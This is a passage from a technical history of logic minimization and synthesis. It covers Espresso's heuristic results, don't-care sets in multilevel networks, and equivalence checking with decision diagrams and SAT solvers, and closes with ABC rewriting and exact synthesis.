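Rudell's results for individual PLAs varied considerably around the average. The heuristic found a true minimum for 76 of the 104 PLAs. It did so for all nine trivial PLAs and 48 of the 54 noncyclic ones, but for only 19 of the 41 cyclic ones. Its worst relative result was 7.5% above the minimum, on max512, where it returned 143 terms instead of 133. For the four-bit multiplier it returned 128 terms, and strong mode reduced this only to 127. On 5xp1, strong mode did worse than the normal heuristic, returning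 64 terms when the normal heuristic had found the minimum of 63.

The 1% figure also comes only from PLAs that the exact program could solve, which were the easier ones. Rudell had bounds for a few of the others, including 9sym, a nine-input function in the same family as the not-all-equal function. It is true when between three and six inputs are 1. Neither exact program finished it in five hours. But 84 of its input combinations have exactly three 1s, and no implicant can cover two of them, since it would also have to cover a combination with fewer than three 1s, where the function is false. Any cover therefore needs at least 84 terms. The normal heuristic returned 85 terms and strong mode returned 84, so strong mode's answer was a minimum.

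The heuristic did worse on other hard cases. On ex5 it returned 74 terms, although Rudell knew of a cover with 67 and had a lower bound of 59. On max1024 it returned 274 terms, while the best known cover had 267 and the lower bound was 239. Nobody could tell how much of the gap between those last two figures was due to a weak bound. On pdc, a PLA from a real design with too many prime implicants to list, the heuristic needed more than 120 terms and the best known cover had 100, so its result was at least 20% above the minimum. Shift and ts10 also had too many prime implicants to list, but every term in the heuristic's covers for them was an essential prime implicant, which proves those covers minimal.

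### When two programs agreed and both were wrong

When the exact minimum is unknown, one way to judge a heuristic is to compare it with another. Rudell had results for 65 of the PLAs from a second minimizer, Prestol-II, which Marc Bartholomeus and Hugo De Man had written at the University of Leuven. Espresso-MV used 6,693 terms in total and Prestol-II used 6,696. Since the two programs were written separately, such a small difference would seem to mean that both were close to the best possible.

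Eleven random functions showed that this inference is unsafe. De Man had supplied them, and Rudell reported them separately because they behaved so differently from the rest. In each, a random process had set every entry of the truth table to 0, 1 or "don't care". The don't-cares made up between 41% and 87% of the entries. The table gives seven of the eleven:

| Function | Don't-cares | MINI | Prestol-II | Espresso-MV | Strong mode | Minimum |
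|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fout | 41% | 48 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 40 |
| test1 | 50% | 138 | 123 | 126 | 115 | 103 to 111 |
| bench1 | 68% | 177 | 148 | 140 | 128 | 111 to 126 |
| exam | 87% | 86 | 59 | 70 | 66 | at least 52 |
| ex1010 | 70% | 389 | 246 | 302 | 264 | unknown |
| test3 | 71% | 922 | 552 | 558 | 491 | unknown |
| test2 | 71% | no result | no result | 1,118 | 995 | unknown |

Rudell ran strong mode on test3 and got 491 terms, 61 fewer than the previous best. The minimum may be lower still. Espresso-MV had returned 558 terms and Prestol-II 552, and because these results were so close, people had assumed that both were near the minimum. On test2, strong mode cut the cover from 1,118 terms to 995 but took seven hours.

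On fout, Prestol-II and both modes of Espresso-MV all returned 42 terms, but the exact mode found a cover with 40. Heuristics for this problem share a basic design in which they enlarge terms, prune them and perturb the result, so it is not surprising that they sometimes get stuck at similar sizes. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they have found the minimum.

Rudell attributed the difficulty of these functions to the number of don't-cares and how widely they were scattered. When most of the table is don't-cares, each term can grow in many directions, and EXPAND has to choose one with little to guide it. There are also very many prime implicants, few of which are essential, and most of the covering tables were cyclic. Designers rarely need to minimize random tables, so we cannot use these results to predict how Espresso would do on an actual chip. They do show that the 1% figure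 depended on the kind of function tested, and that a large don't-care set can make a heuristic's answer much less reliable even as it makes smaller covers possible.

Strong mode did not always produce the smallest reported cover. The Prestol-II paper reported 246 terms for ex1010 and 59 for exam, both well below Espresso-MV's best results. Rudell noted that he had not seen or verified either cover.

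### Errors, and a check on every output

Comparing the programs' results exposed mistakes in the programs. McBoole detected that its own solution for the PLA 5xp1 was wrong, and its author corrected the program after hearing of the problem. Espresso-MV's exact mode later proved that a published Prestol-II result for the PLA m2 was wrong, and Prestol-II's developers acknowledged and fixed the error. For a third PLA, l8err, McBoole and Espresso-MV differed by one in their counts of prime implicants, and McBoole's author was still investigating when Rudell wrote his report. The Espresso book's test for essential prime implicants was also flawed, since it was valid only for functions with a single output.

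Knowing the minimum can reveal some of these errors, since a cover with fewer terms cannot be correct. But a wrong cover can also have a plausible number of terms, so comparing sizes across programs is a poor way to catch such a mistake.

Espresso-MV therefore checks its own output every time it minimizes a function, unless the user asks for something else. It keeps a copy of the original cover, and its last step, VERIFY, compares this copy with the result. If F is the original cover, G the minimized one and D the don't-care set, VERIFY confirms two things:

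- Every input that F covers is also in G or D.
- Every input that G covers is also in F or D.

The first condition ensures that the new circuit outputs 1 wherever it must, and the second ensures that it outputs 0 wherever it must. If either fails, the program stops with an error message instead of returning the cover.

Each condition means that one cover contains every term of another. To check one term, a program can restrict the first cover to the inputs where the term is true and test whether the result is always true. In the worst case this test is as hard as the NP-complete problems, but Rudell found that such checks took only a small fraction of Espresso-MV's running time, because the program keeps splitting the function on one variable at a time until the answer is obvious. VERIFY proves its result for every input instead of testing a sample. It cannot check whether the designer specified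 the right function or the right don't-cares. Later programs could check much larger circuits.

With this check in place, an imperfect minimizer could only make the chip larger and slower. A PLA with 101 rows instead of 100 is about 1% larger and about 1% slower, and it computes the same function. A designer who cares about the last percent can try strong mode or leave the exact program running overnight. The harm from an error in the function, however, has no relation to the error's size. Five wrong cells in the Pentium's division table forced Intel to replace the chips, while the table's surplus rows only used up a little silicon.

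## Networks of gates and the use of don't-care conditions, 1981 to 2011

A PLA computes every function in two levels, ANDs followed by ORs. A network of gates can have more levels, and several gates can share the output of one. Such a network can need far fewer gates, as it does for the parity function, but the extra levels make it slower because a signal that passes through more gates arrives later. Course slides from UC San Diego describe the two-level form as the fastest in levels of logic but usually the worst in area. According to *Logic Synthesis in a Nutshell* (Jiang and Devadas, 2008), PLAs were popular for control logic in the 1970s, and circuits with many levels became practical in the 1980s.

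### Acceptable circuits instead of minimum ones

IBM's earlier programs for logic design, including MINI, were all based on PLAs. In 1979 the company began a different kind of program, the Logic Synthesis System (LSS). *EDA In IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) explains that the running time of PLA minimization grew exponentially, and that most IBM designers by then assembled chips from a library of ready-made gates. The LSS team also observed that "the design did not need to be optimal", since the logic engineers drew by hand was not optimal either. The LSS design had to meet the same requirements as the hand-drawn logic, such as speed, area and ease of testing.

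LSS translates a specification into a naive circuit and then improves it with local transformations, each of which replaces a few gates with an equivalent group. Joyner, Berman and colleagues (1981), in *Logic Synthesis Through Local Transformations*, describe a designer applying these transformations until the circuit is acceptable for manufacture. Every step preserves the function, so the result is correct. Darringer, in *Automated logic synthesis*, reports that the running time is nearly linear in the size of the circuit. Joyner and colleagues argued that because engineering changes had become so expensive, correctness mattered more than before and the number of gates mattered less.

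In *A New Look at Logic Synthesis*, Darringer and Joyner (1980) found no record of a commercial success among earlier attempts at logic synthesis, which had concentrated on minimization. LSS went into production in 1982. One IBM project used it for 90% of its more than 100 chip parts, according to *LSS* (Darringer, 1984).

By 1996 Rudell was working at Synopsys, which sells synthesis software. "Rarely is the smallest or the fastest circuit acceptable," Rudell wrote in *Tutorial*, a conference paper on the design of such systems. A designer sets a target speed and wants the smallest circuit that meets it, but can't know the exact area and speed until the gates are placed on the chip and wired together. Halving the number of levels will almost certainly make the circuit faster, but a 20% gain predicted by a rough model of delay may disappear in the finished layout.

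A single run of a synthesis system handled about 1,000 gates in 1985 and 10,000 in 1995, by Rudell's estimate. Nobody could compute the minimum for circuits of this size, so researchers could no longer grade a heuristic against exact answers, as Rudell had graded Espresso in 1986. Instead, they compared the heuristic's result with the original circuit or with another program's output.

Darringer and colleagues recall that heuristic synthesis could also produce a completely different circuit after a seemingly trivial change to the specification, wasting any work engineers had done on the old circuit. IBM's next system, BooleDozer, could read both versions of a design and protect the logic that had not changed.

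### Algebraic factoring in MIS and SIS

*MIS* (Brayton, Rudell and colleagues, 1987) presented Berkeley's multilevel program of the same name. Its successor, SIS, included all of MIS's methods and added others for circuits with registers, which store values from one clock cycle to the next. Both programs represent a circuit as a network of nodes. Each node computes a function of its inputs, usually written as an OR of product terms, so Espresso can still minimize the formula inside a node. Deciding which nodes the network should contain is harder.

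The usual approach is to find expressions that occur in several formulas and compute each one once. Here is Rudell's example, with one letter changed:

| Before factoring | After factoring |
|---|---|
| F = ade or bdeh or cde or k | F = (a or Y)de or k |
| G = bgh or cg or dg or aek | G = (Y or d)g or Xk |
| H = aeg or bc | H = Xg or bc |
| | X = ae |
| | Y = bh or c |

The formulas on the left have 26 literals and those on the right have 19. To find X and Y, a program only has to treat the formulas as ordinary polynomials, with OR as addition and AND as multiplication. This method, called algebraic factoring, is fast because it ignores the laws of logic that don't hold in arithmetic, such as the law that "a and a'" is always false.

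Ignoring those laws also rules out some good circuits. The not-all-equal function can be written as (a or b or c)(a' or b' or c'), which is true when at least one input is 1 and at least one is 0. Multiplying this out gives nine products, of which three, aa', bb' and cc', are never true. The other six are the function's prime implicants. A designer can build the factored form from three gates: an OR, an AND with its output inverted, and an AND to combine them. An algebraic method cannot find this form because the three contradictory products do not appear in any of the function's covers.

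Sentovich, Singh and colleagues (1992), in *SIS*, accepted this restriction because they knew of no decomposition method using the full laws of logic that performed well with a reasonable amount of computation. Four years later, Rudell similarly judged that decision diagrams had revived interest in the older, more general methods, but that these methods had not produced clearly better results on a wide range of circuits or kept up with growing circuit sizes.

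Searching for algebraic factors could still be slow. MIS looked for kernels. A kernel is what remains when a formula is divided by a product term, provided that at least two terms remain and no literal appears in all of them. A formula can have exponentially more kernels than terms, and MIS usually had to repeat the search after each extraction. SIS added a method called fast extract, which considers only factors that have two terms or are a single term with two literals. It scores each candidate by how many literals it would save, extracts the best one, updates the other scores and repeats. Sentovich and colleagues found that fast extract gave results comparable to those from kernels and in many cases ran substantially faster. X and Y in the example are both small enough for fast extract to consider.

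*SIS*, a set of tutorial slides from UCLA, shows a complete sequence of SIS commands reducing the test circuit C1908 from 400 nodes to 152 and from 800 literals to 553.

### Three kinds of don't-care

A node in a network has more freedom than a standalone PLA because the surrounding gates limit which inputs it receives and sometimes hide its output. Designers distinguish three kinds of don't-care.

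External don't-cares come from outside the circuit, like the three numbers that the sliding switch never sends. In SIS the designer describes them with a second network, which outputs 1 whenever either value is allowed. Unused state codes are another common source. A controller with 93 states, like the one that Espresso-MV minimized, needs at least seven bits to store its state. Seven bits have 128 combinations, which leaves 35 unused.

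A satisfiability don't-care is a combination of signals that can never reach a node because of how the network computes them. Suppose that one gate computes p = "a and b" and another computes q = "a or b". Then p = 1 with q = 0 is impossible. A node that computes the exclusive-or of p and q, normally "p'q or pq'", can be reduced to p'q. In general, if a gate computes a signal y as the function g, no combination in which y differs from g can occur:

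SDC(y) = y XOR g

An observability don't-care is a situation in which a signal's value cannot affect any output. To find these situations, we compute each output twice, once with the signal y set to 0 and once with it set to 1. The exclusive-or of the two results is called the Boolean difference:

∂z/∂y = z(y=0) XOR z(y=1)

It is 1 exactly when changing y would change z. The observability don't-cares are the inputs for which this happens at none of the outputs z₁ to zₘ:

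ODC(y) = NOT (∂z₁/∂y OR ∂z₂/∂y OR … OR ∂zₘ/∂y)

For example, let f be the not-all-equal function of a, b and c, and let the circuit's only output be z = a AND f. Setting f to 0 gives z = 0, and setting it to 1 gives z = a. The Boolean difference is therefore a, and the observability don't-cares are all the inputs with a = 0. On the other four inputs f is true unless b and c are both 1, so f shrinks to "b' or c'":

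| abc | Original f | Simplified f | Output z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplified formula has two literals instead of six, and z is the same on every input. Half of the table's entries are don't-cares. They form a single block, unlike the scattered ones in the random PLAs, so it is easy to see how the terms should expand.

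### Why a designer cannot use every don't-care at once

Don't-cares inside a network depend on the rest of the network, and using one can invalidate another. Suppose two gates compute the same signal, with outputs x and y, and the circuit's output is "x or y". When y is 1, the output is 1 whatever x is, so x is unobservable. When y is 0, x is 0 too. A minimizer can therefore replace x with a constant 0, and the circuit still works because y supplies the correct value. By the same reasoning, it can replace y with a constant 0 instead. But if it makes both replacements, the output is always 0, which is wrong whenever the original signal is 1.

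Each replacement is safe on its own. Both don't-care sets are correct for the original circuit, but each is valid only while the other signal stays unchanged. At least one of the signals must be 1 when the output should be 1, and no pair of separate don't-care sets can express this condition without ruling out some allowed replacements.

One remedy is to update the don't-cares after every change. Once x is constant, y is always observable and must stay. The other is to give each node a smaller set of don't-cares, chosen so that a program can use all the sets together. In the example, x could keep its full set while y gets none, or the reverse. Saburo Muroga and colleagues had developed such compatible sets for networks of NOR gates. In *The use of observability and external don't cares*, Savoj and Brayton (1990) extended the method to nodes that compute any function and built it into MIS-II.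 Compatible sets rule out some valid simplifications, and which ones depends on the order in which the program processes the nodes.

Don't-care sets were also hard to compute. Damiani and De Micheli (1990), in *Efficient Computation of Exact and Simplified Observability Don't Care Sets*, showed how to compute a node's observability don't-cares, exactly or approximately, from the sets at adjacent nodes. SIS computed compatible sets by working backward through the network from the outputs.

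### From the whole network to a window

A program must also express the don't-cares in a form that the minimizer can use. Sentovich and colleagues illustrate this with one node in a very small network. The direct method gave Espresso 33 product terms in 15 variables to connect the node's inputs with its don't-cares. They then translated the don't-cares into combinations of the node's own inputs, which reduced the problem to seven terms in five variables. Espresso reached the same simplified formula both times. But SIS used decision diagrams of the whole network for this translation, and on larger circuits the diagrams could become too large for the computer. SIS could stop the calculation when that happened.

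Mishchenko and Brayton changed three parts of this procedure in *SAT-Based Complete Don't-Care Computation for Network Optimization* (2007), work they had presented at a workshop in 2004 and at a conference in 2005. They replaced compatible don't-cares with the complete set for one node, which they used before computing the set for the next node. They limited each calculation to a window, a small region around the node. They also replaced decision diagrams with a SAT solver, a program that finds an assignment making a logical formula true or proves that none exists.

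A 2 × 2 window extends two levels back from the node toward the inputs and two levels forward toward the outputs. It also includes nearby paths that split and rejoin, because these are a major source of don't-cares. In the circuit z = a AND f, where a is also an input to f, the signal a reaches the output both directly and through f. When a is 0, z is 0 regardless of f, so f's output doesn't matter. A window around f that left out the AND gate would not include this don't-care.

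The program works as if any combination of values could enter the window and every signal leaving it mattered. It can therefore miss real don't-cares and the simplifications they might allow. But it cannot introduce false don't-cares, so a simplification that is valid in the window is also valid in the full circuit.

To find the don't-cares, Mishchenko and Brayton compare two copies of the window that differ only by an inverter on the node's output. If an input makes the copies' outputs differ, the node affects the result for that input, so it must handle the combination of values it receives correctly. Random simulation finds many of these combinations quickly. The SAT solver then searches for one that the simulation missed, adds it to the list, excludes it from further searches and repeats. When the solver proves that no more exist, every combination not on the list is a don't-care. Often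 the simulation has already found them all, but the solver is still needed to prove it. Mishchenko, Zhang and colleagues (2006), in *Using simulation and satisfiability to compute flexibilities in Boolean networks*, applied the same two methods together to other kinds of freedom in a network.

The number of combinations doubles with each input added to the node, so Mishchenko and Brayton recommended the method for nodes with about ten inputs or fewer. Most nodes met this limit, and a program could split larger ones first.

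They tested complete don't-cares and windows separately from the SAT solver, using decision diagrams throughout. The table gives five of the fourteen circuits, with the number of literals and the running time in seconds:

| Circuit | Literals at start | Compatible sets, whole network | Complete sets, whole network | Complete sets, 2 × 2 window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dalu | 2,976 | 2,140 (64.8 s) | 1,741 (2.1 s) | 2,250 (0.8 s) |
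| c2670 | 1,570 | 1,189 (4.9 s) | 1,215 (2.8 s) | 1,411 (0.3 s) |
| c5315 | 3,531 | 3,184 (31.5 s) | 3,168 (7.3 s) | 3,176 (0.9 s) |
| i10 | 4,355 | did not finish | 3,809 (82.2 s) | 3,853 (1.2 s) |
| c1355 | 992 | 984 (22.8 s) | 992 (86.7 s) | 992 (0.2 s) |

On average, compatible don't-care sets removed 12% of the literals, complete sets removed 14%, and complete sets restricted to a window removed 10%. The windowed version took 7% as long as the SIS command that used compatible sets. Complete sets contained about 20% more don't-cares than compatible ones but removed only slightly more literals. On c2670, compatible sets gave the smaller circuit, which Mishchenko and Brayton attribute to a better ordering of the nodes.

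The windows performed unevenly across circuits, which the averages do not show. On c5315, the windowed version saved eight fewer literals than the whole-network version. On dalu it saved 509 fewer, losing about two-fifths of the whole-network saving. On i10 it saved 44 fewer but cut the time from 82 seconds to about one.

Methods based on decision diagrams of the whole network could not run on larger circuits. Mishchenko and Brayton used 2 × 2 windows with the SAT solver on eleven of these circuits and removed 21% of the literals on average. They reduced the largest, b17, from 57,311 literals to 49,067 in 36 seconds. A longer sequence of commands that included this step reduced it to 37,877 in 105 seconds. The SAT solver was faster than decision diagrams, and its advantage grew with window size, from 20% for 1 × 1 windows to more than sevenfold for 4 × 4. In 2011 Mishchenko, Brayton and two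 colleagues published a version in which the solver also derived the node's new function.

These figures measure improvement over a starting circuit, so they don't show how close the circuits were to the minimum. A large improvement is easier when the starting circuit is wasteful. The improvements behind the 21% average range from 7% on b15 to 39% on b14.

### When the surroundings change

A simplified node is correct only in the network for which the program simplified it. Suppose the program has simplified f to "b' or c'", and an engineer then connects f to a second output that needs the original not-all-equal function. The second output will be wrong on inputs 000 and 011. The first output is still right on all eight inputs, so testing it would not reveal the problem.

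This situation is likely on large chips, because separate teams design and revise different parts. In Rudell's example, a program simplifies module B using B's connections to modules A and C. If a designer later rewrites C to fix a bug, the new C may depend on behavior that the program removed from B. Synthesis software therefore often had to leave don't-cares from connections between modules unused, so that a designer could replace one module without repeating the work on the others.

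Moving registers can cause a similar problem. SIS can move a register from one side of a gate to the other to shorten the clock cycle. The gates still compute the same functions, but SIS computes don't-cares within the region bounded by the registers, so Sentovich and colleagues warn that the move invalidates any don't-cares already computed.

A circuit with registers may also start in a state the designer assumed was impossible. Damiani and De Micheli note that their model of such circuits assumes a reachable starting state. If the 93-state controller powers up with one of its 35 unused codes, or an electrical disturbance puts it there, its next state is whichever one helped make the formula small. The controller could move from one unused code to another indefinitely. A designer can prevent this by specifying that every unused code leads back to a known state, but this gives up the don't-cares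 and may require more gates.

In one documented case, the Pentium's division table received an input that was supposed to be impossible. The error came from the table's specification rather than from minimization, so comparing the minimized table with its specification would not have exposed it.

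## Equivalence proofs and exact answers for small pieces, 1986 to 2026

A synthesis program makes thousands of changes to a large circuit, and one wrong change can ruin the chip. Some changes rely on don't-cares that an earlier change may have invalidated. A set of slides on industrial practice, *robust latch mapping for combinational equivalence checking*, lists other sources of error: bugs in the synthesis tool, trouble passing a design between tools, and changes designers make by hand. Testing cannot rule these errors out, because a circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs. Engineers therefore run an equivalence check to prove that the finished circuit gives the same output as the original, called the golden model, on every input that matters.

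Espresso's VERIFY step does this for covers. Networks with many levels needed another method, and Randal Bryant published one in 1986.

### Decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram is a flowchart for evaluating a function. Each node tests one input and has one branch for 0 and one for 1, and every path ends at an answer of 0 or 1. Bryant, in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, required all paths to test the inputs in the same order. A program then reduces the diagram by removing any node whose two branches lead to the same place and merging identical subdiagrams. Bryant proved that for a given order, each function has exactly one reduced diagram, so two circuits are equivalent if and only if their reduced diagrams match.

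For the not-all-equal function, the diagram first tests a. If a is 0, the rest of the diagram computes "b or c", and if a is 1, it computes "b' or c'". The diagram has seven nodes, including the two answer nodes. The four-term cover, both three-term covers and the factored form all reduce to this diagram.

To build the diagram for a circuit, a program starts at the inputs and combines diagrams gate by gate. Each combination takes time at most proportional to the product of the two diagrams' sizes, so the method is fast while the diagrams stay small, as they often do. For example, the parity function of thirty inputs needs more than half a billion product terms, but its diagram has 61 nodes.

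The order of the inputs can greatly affect the size of the diagram. With the order a, b, c, d, e, f, the function "ab or cd or ef" needs 8 nodes, while "ad or be or cf" needs 16. The second function needs more because its diagram has to distinguish all eight combinations of a, b and c before it reaches d, e and f. With forty inputs, the first pattern needs 42 nodes and the second about two million. Finding the best order is intractable, but in Bryant's experience, someone who understood the circuit could usually choose an adequate one.

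No variable order keeps the diagrams small for multipliers. Bryant proved that some output of an n-bit multiplier needs at least 2^(n/8) nodes whatever the order. That bound is only 256 nodes for 64 bits, but the measured sizes were far larger. Up to 8 bits, no output needed more than 5,000 nodes, and above 10 bits some needed more than 100,000. According to the slides *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, the outputs of a 16-bit multiplier together take 40,563,945 nodes, and each additional bit multiplies that total by 2.86. At that rate, a 32-bit multiplier would need about 800 trillion nodes.

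### Asking a solver for a difference

In *Verification of large synthesized designs*, Brand (1993) observed that existing methods could compare only a limited range of functions. He extended the range with a program that generates test inputs. Engineers credit this work with the miter, a circuit that feeds the same inputs to the two circuits being compared. An exclusive-or gate compares each pair of corresponding outputs, and an OR gate combines the results, so the miter outputs 1 exactly when the two circuits' outputs differ. Researchers have since used the same construction to compare neural networks.

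A program translates the miter into a logical formula. Each gate adds a few clauses, which are ORs of literals. For example, the clauses "g' or x", "g' or y" and "g or x' or y'" are all true exactly when g equals "x and y". The program also requires the miter's output to be 1, then passes the formula to a SAT solver. If the solver finds an assignment that satisfies the formula, the engineer has an input on which the circuits differ. If it proves that no such assignment exists, the circuits are equivalent.

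Unlike a decision diagram, this formula grows only in proportion to the circuit, but solving it may take exponential time. Deciding whether two circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete. A difference is easy to confirm once found, but no one knows how to give a short proof for every pair of equivalent circuits.

SAT solvers improved greatly around this time. Older solvers chose a value for a variable, worked out what followed, and reversed the latest choice when they reached a contradiction. Suppose such a solver sets a to 1, then ten irrelevant variables, then d to 1, which contradicts a. It reverses d, but it may meet the same contradiction for each of the 1,024 settings of the ten variables. *GRASP* (Marques Silva, 1996) presented a solver that analyzes each contradiction to find its cause. Here it would add the clause "a' or d'" to the formula and jump back past the ten irrelevant choices.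 Marques-Silva and Malik note that this technique, called clause learning, helped greatly on structured formulas, as opposed to random ones.

Most of the next gain came from engineering. In *Chaff* (2001), Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues found faster ways to work out the consequences of each choice and to pick the next variable. Their solver was ten to a hundred times faster than GRASP and other solvers on difficult problems. In *The Quest for Efficient Boolean Satisfiability Solvers*, Malik put the practical limit at roughly 100 variables for decision diagrams in 1986, 1,000 for GRASP and 10,000 for Chaff.

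### Matching the circuits from the inside

A miter for a large chip contains far more than 10,000 signals, so checkers prove many small equivalences inside it before trying to prove that the outputs match. *Robust Boolean Reasoning for Equivalence Checking and Functional Property Verification* (Kuehlmann, Paruthi and colleagues, 2002) combined decision diagrams, a SAT solver and simulation for this purpose. All three worked on an and-inverter graph (AIG), a circuit made only of two-input AND gates and inverters. An inverter is a mark on a connection, so the size of the graph is its number of AND gates. The factored form of the not-all-equal function has five AND gates.

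Later checkers relied mainly on the SAT solver, in a procedure called SAT sweeping:

1. The program builds the miter as an AIG. Before it adds a gate, it looks for an existing gate with the same two inputs and reuses it if there is one. This step is called structural hashing.
2. It simulates the miter on random inputs and groups the gates that have always had equal values, or always opposite ones.
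3. Starting near the inputs, it asks the SAT solver whether two gates in a group can ever differ. If the solver proves that they can't, the program merges them. If the solver finds an input that separates them, the program simulates that input too, which often splits other groups.
4. It continues toward the outputs, where the final comparison may by then be trivial.

For example, one circuit may compute (ab)c and the other a(bc). Structural hashing doesn't match them because their gates have different inputs, but the solver easily proves them equivalent. Once the program merges the two, the gates that use them share an input, so the circuits differ less when the next proof begins.

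This works because one circuit was usually derived from the other, and most synthesis steps leave many internal signals unchanged. Two unrelated circuits for the same function might have no internal signals in common, so sweeping would accomplish nothing. Simplifying with don't-cares also removes matching signals. In the circuit z = a AND f, for example, the simplified f differs from the original on 000 and 011, so a sweeper cannot merge the two. *SAT Sweeping Using Local Observability Don't-Cares* (Zhu, Kitchen and colleagues, 2006) extended the procedure to merge signals when such a difference cannot be observed nearby.

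Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking* (2006), added a third technique, minimizing the miter itself. A quick simplification pass merges pairs such as (ab)c and a(bc) without calling the solver, and one such pass solved an industrial miter that had gone unsolved for hours. The combined checker solved each of 18 test miters, with 33,000 to 223,000 gates, within 94 seconds, while the solver MiniSat, given the whole miter at once, failed on 14 after half an hour. This comparison favors the new checker, because the researchers had sized each miter to take about a minute to solve. On 16 industrial miters, MiniSat failed on ten but was faster than the new checker on five. The procedure therefore begins each round with a brief attempt on the whole miter.

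Biere, Fazekas and colleagues (2024), in *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping*, built the matching of internal signals into Kissat, a leading SAT solver. They compared hundreds of circuits with exact copies of themselves and with versions that a synthesis program had optimized. The table shows how many comparisons each program finished within 5,000 seconds:

| Comparison | Total | Sweeping in ABC | Kissat | Kissat without matching |
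|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 circuits, exact copies | 341 | 341 | 341 | 329 |
| 2012 circuits, optimized | 341 | 335 | 336 | 330 |
| 2020 circuits, exact copies | 324 | 324 | 324 | 296 |
| 2020 circuits, optimized | 324 | 320 | 309 | 298 |

Without matching, Kissat could not prove within the time limit that 28 of the 2020 circuits were equivalent to themselves. Structural hashing proves such cases immediately. The optimized versions all came from a single command in the synthesis program ABC, so the high success rates apply to circuits that still resemble the original.

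### Multipliers remain hard

Multipliers multiply individual bits and add up the results. If two multipliers add these results in different orders, most of the intermediate sums in one have no counterpart in the other, even though the final products are the same. Adders also contain many exclusive-or gates. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026) describes regions dense with such gates as hard to solve, and notes that aggressive synthesis leaves them in place while destroying the similarity that would help a checker.

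Twenty years of improvements to SAT solvers have made little difference on multiplier problems. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (Liew, 2026) cites an evaluation on multiplier benchmarks from the 2025 SAT Competition in which the newer solver Kissat did no better than MiniSat.

Liew's theorem, from October 2026, explains part of the difficulty. A clause-learning solver implicitly builds a resolution proof, so it can't finish in fewer steps than the shortest resolution proof. Each step takes two clauses that conflict in one variable, removes that variable, and joins the remaining parts with OR. This is Quine's 1955 rule for combining product terms, with OR in place of AND. Liew proved that for n-bit numbers, every resolution proof of (xy)z = x(yz) has at least 2^(c(n/log n)^(1/4)) steps for some constant c > 0.

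The theorem covers standard multiplier designs, but it describes only how proof length grows with bit width. With c = 1, the bound for 64 bits is less than four steps, so it cannot explain failures at the widths engineers use. The theorem also concerns associativity rather than whether two designs compute the same product. For xy = yx, Beame and Liew had already found proofs whose length grows only as n^6 log n. That is about five billion steps for 32 bits, ignoring the constant factor, and solvers do not find these proofs.

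Engineers mostly avoid the problem. Some checkers treat gates as polynomials and use algebra to show that the circuit computes a product. For a standard multiplier, an algebraic proof that xy = yx as whole numbers needs only about n^2 steps. *ReVEAL* (2025) instead infers how an optimized multiplier is organized and picks a verified multiplier with the same organization from a library, so that a SAT-based checker has two similar circuits to compare. General-purpose solvers for arithmetic formulas first rewrite products into a standard order, so the SAT solver doesn't have to prove that xy = yx. Liew notes that these workarounds are incomplete, and that when they fail, every major solver translates the multiplication into individual gates.

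### ABC and the 222 classes

The and-inverter graph came from verification, but the Berkeley group that had written SIS found it also worked well for minimization. Their new program, ABC, simplifies the graph through many small replacements, much as IBM's LSS did with gates in 1981. Brayton and Mishchenko (2010) report that ABC handles designs with millions of nodes, while SIS runs for many hours on them without finishing.

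There are 65,536 functions of four inputs. Many differ only in the order of their inputs or in which inputs and outputs are inverted, and neither change adds nodes to an AIG. Treating such functions as the same leaves 222 classes. Mishchenko, Chatterjee and Brayton, in *DAG-Aware AIG Rewriting* (2006), found that only about a hundred of these classes appeared more than once in their benchmarks and only about forty led to improvements. They computed good circuits for the useful classes in advance and stored them in a shared graph of about a thousand nodes.

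ABC visits each gate and finds the regions of logic feeding it that have at most four inputs. It computes each region's function as a 16-bit truth table, looks up the stored circuits for that function's class, and counts how many gates each circuit would add and remove. It makes the replacement that saves the most gates.

A larger circuit can be the better replacement if the rest of the design already computes parts of it. The function abc takes two gates as a(bc) and three as (ab)(ac). If the design already computes ab and ac, the second form adds only one gate, while the first may add two. ABC therefore stores several circuits for a class and counts the added gates each time.

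Each replacement is local, but the process is fast enough to repeat. The table compares a script of ten passes with older programs on a standard set of small benchmarks. Area and delay are averages relative to the unoptimized circuits, after assigning the logic to gates from a library:

| Program | Area | Delay | Running time relative to ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC rewriting | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1 |
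| MVSIS, a successor to SIS | 0.91 | 1.10 | 7 |
| SIS with an extra speed-up step | 0.94 | 0.90 | about 1,000 |

SIS produced faster circuits, but the comparison leaves out several benchmarks on which it did not finish. ABC does not guarantee a minimum, because even if every stored circuit were optimal, a network built from them might not be.

### How far exact synthesis reaches

A SAT solver can find an optimal circuit by testing whether any circuit with r gates computes the function, for r = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The formula for each r has variables for which earlier signals feed each gate and for the value of every signal on every row of the truth table. Its clauses require each gate to compute its output correctly and the last gate's output to match the function. The first satisfiable formula gives a circuit, and no smaller circuit exists because the formulas for smaller r were unsatisfiable.

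That last failure is usually the hardest part. *SAT-based Circuit Local Improvement* (2021) notes that the number of circuits with s gates grows roughly as s raised to a multiple of s. The practical limit depends on how many gates are needed and which kinds are available:

| Functions | Gates | Proofs of minimality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 inputs, 1 output | AND, with free inversion | Complete for all 222 classes; the hardest need 10 gates |
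| 3 inputs, up to 3 outputs | AND, with free inversion | Missing for several classes; circuits have up to 11 gates |
| 3 inputs, up to 3 outputs | AND and exclusive-or, with free inversion | Found for each function; at most 8 gates |
| 5 inputs, 1 output | Any two-input gate | Complete |
| 6 inputs, 1 output | Any two-input gate | Difficult even for single functions |

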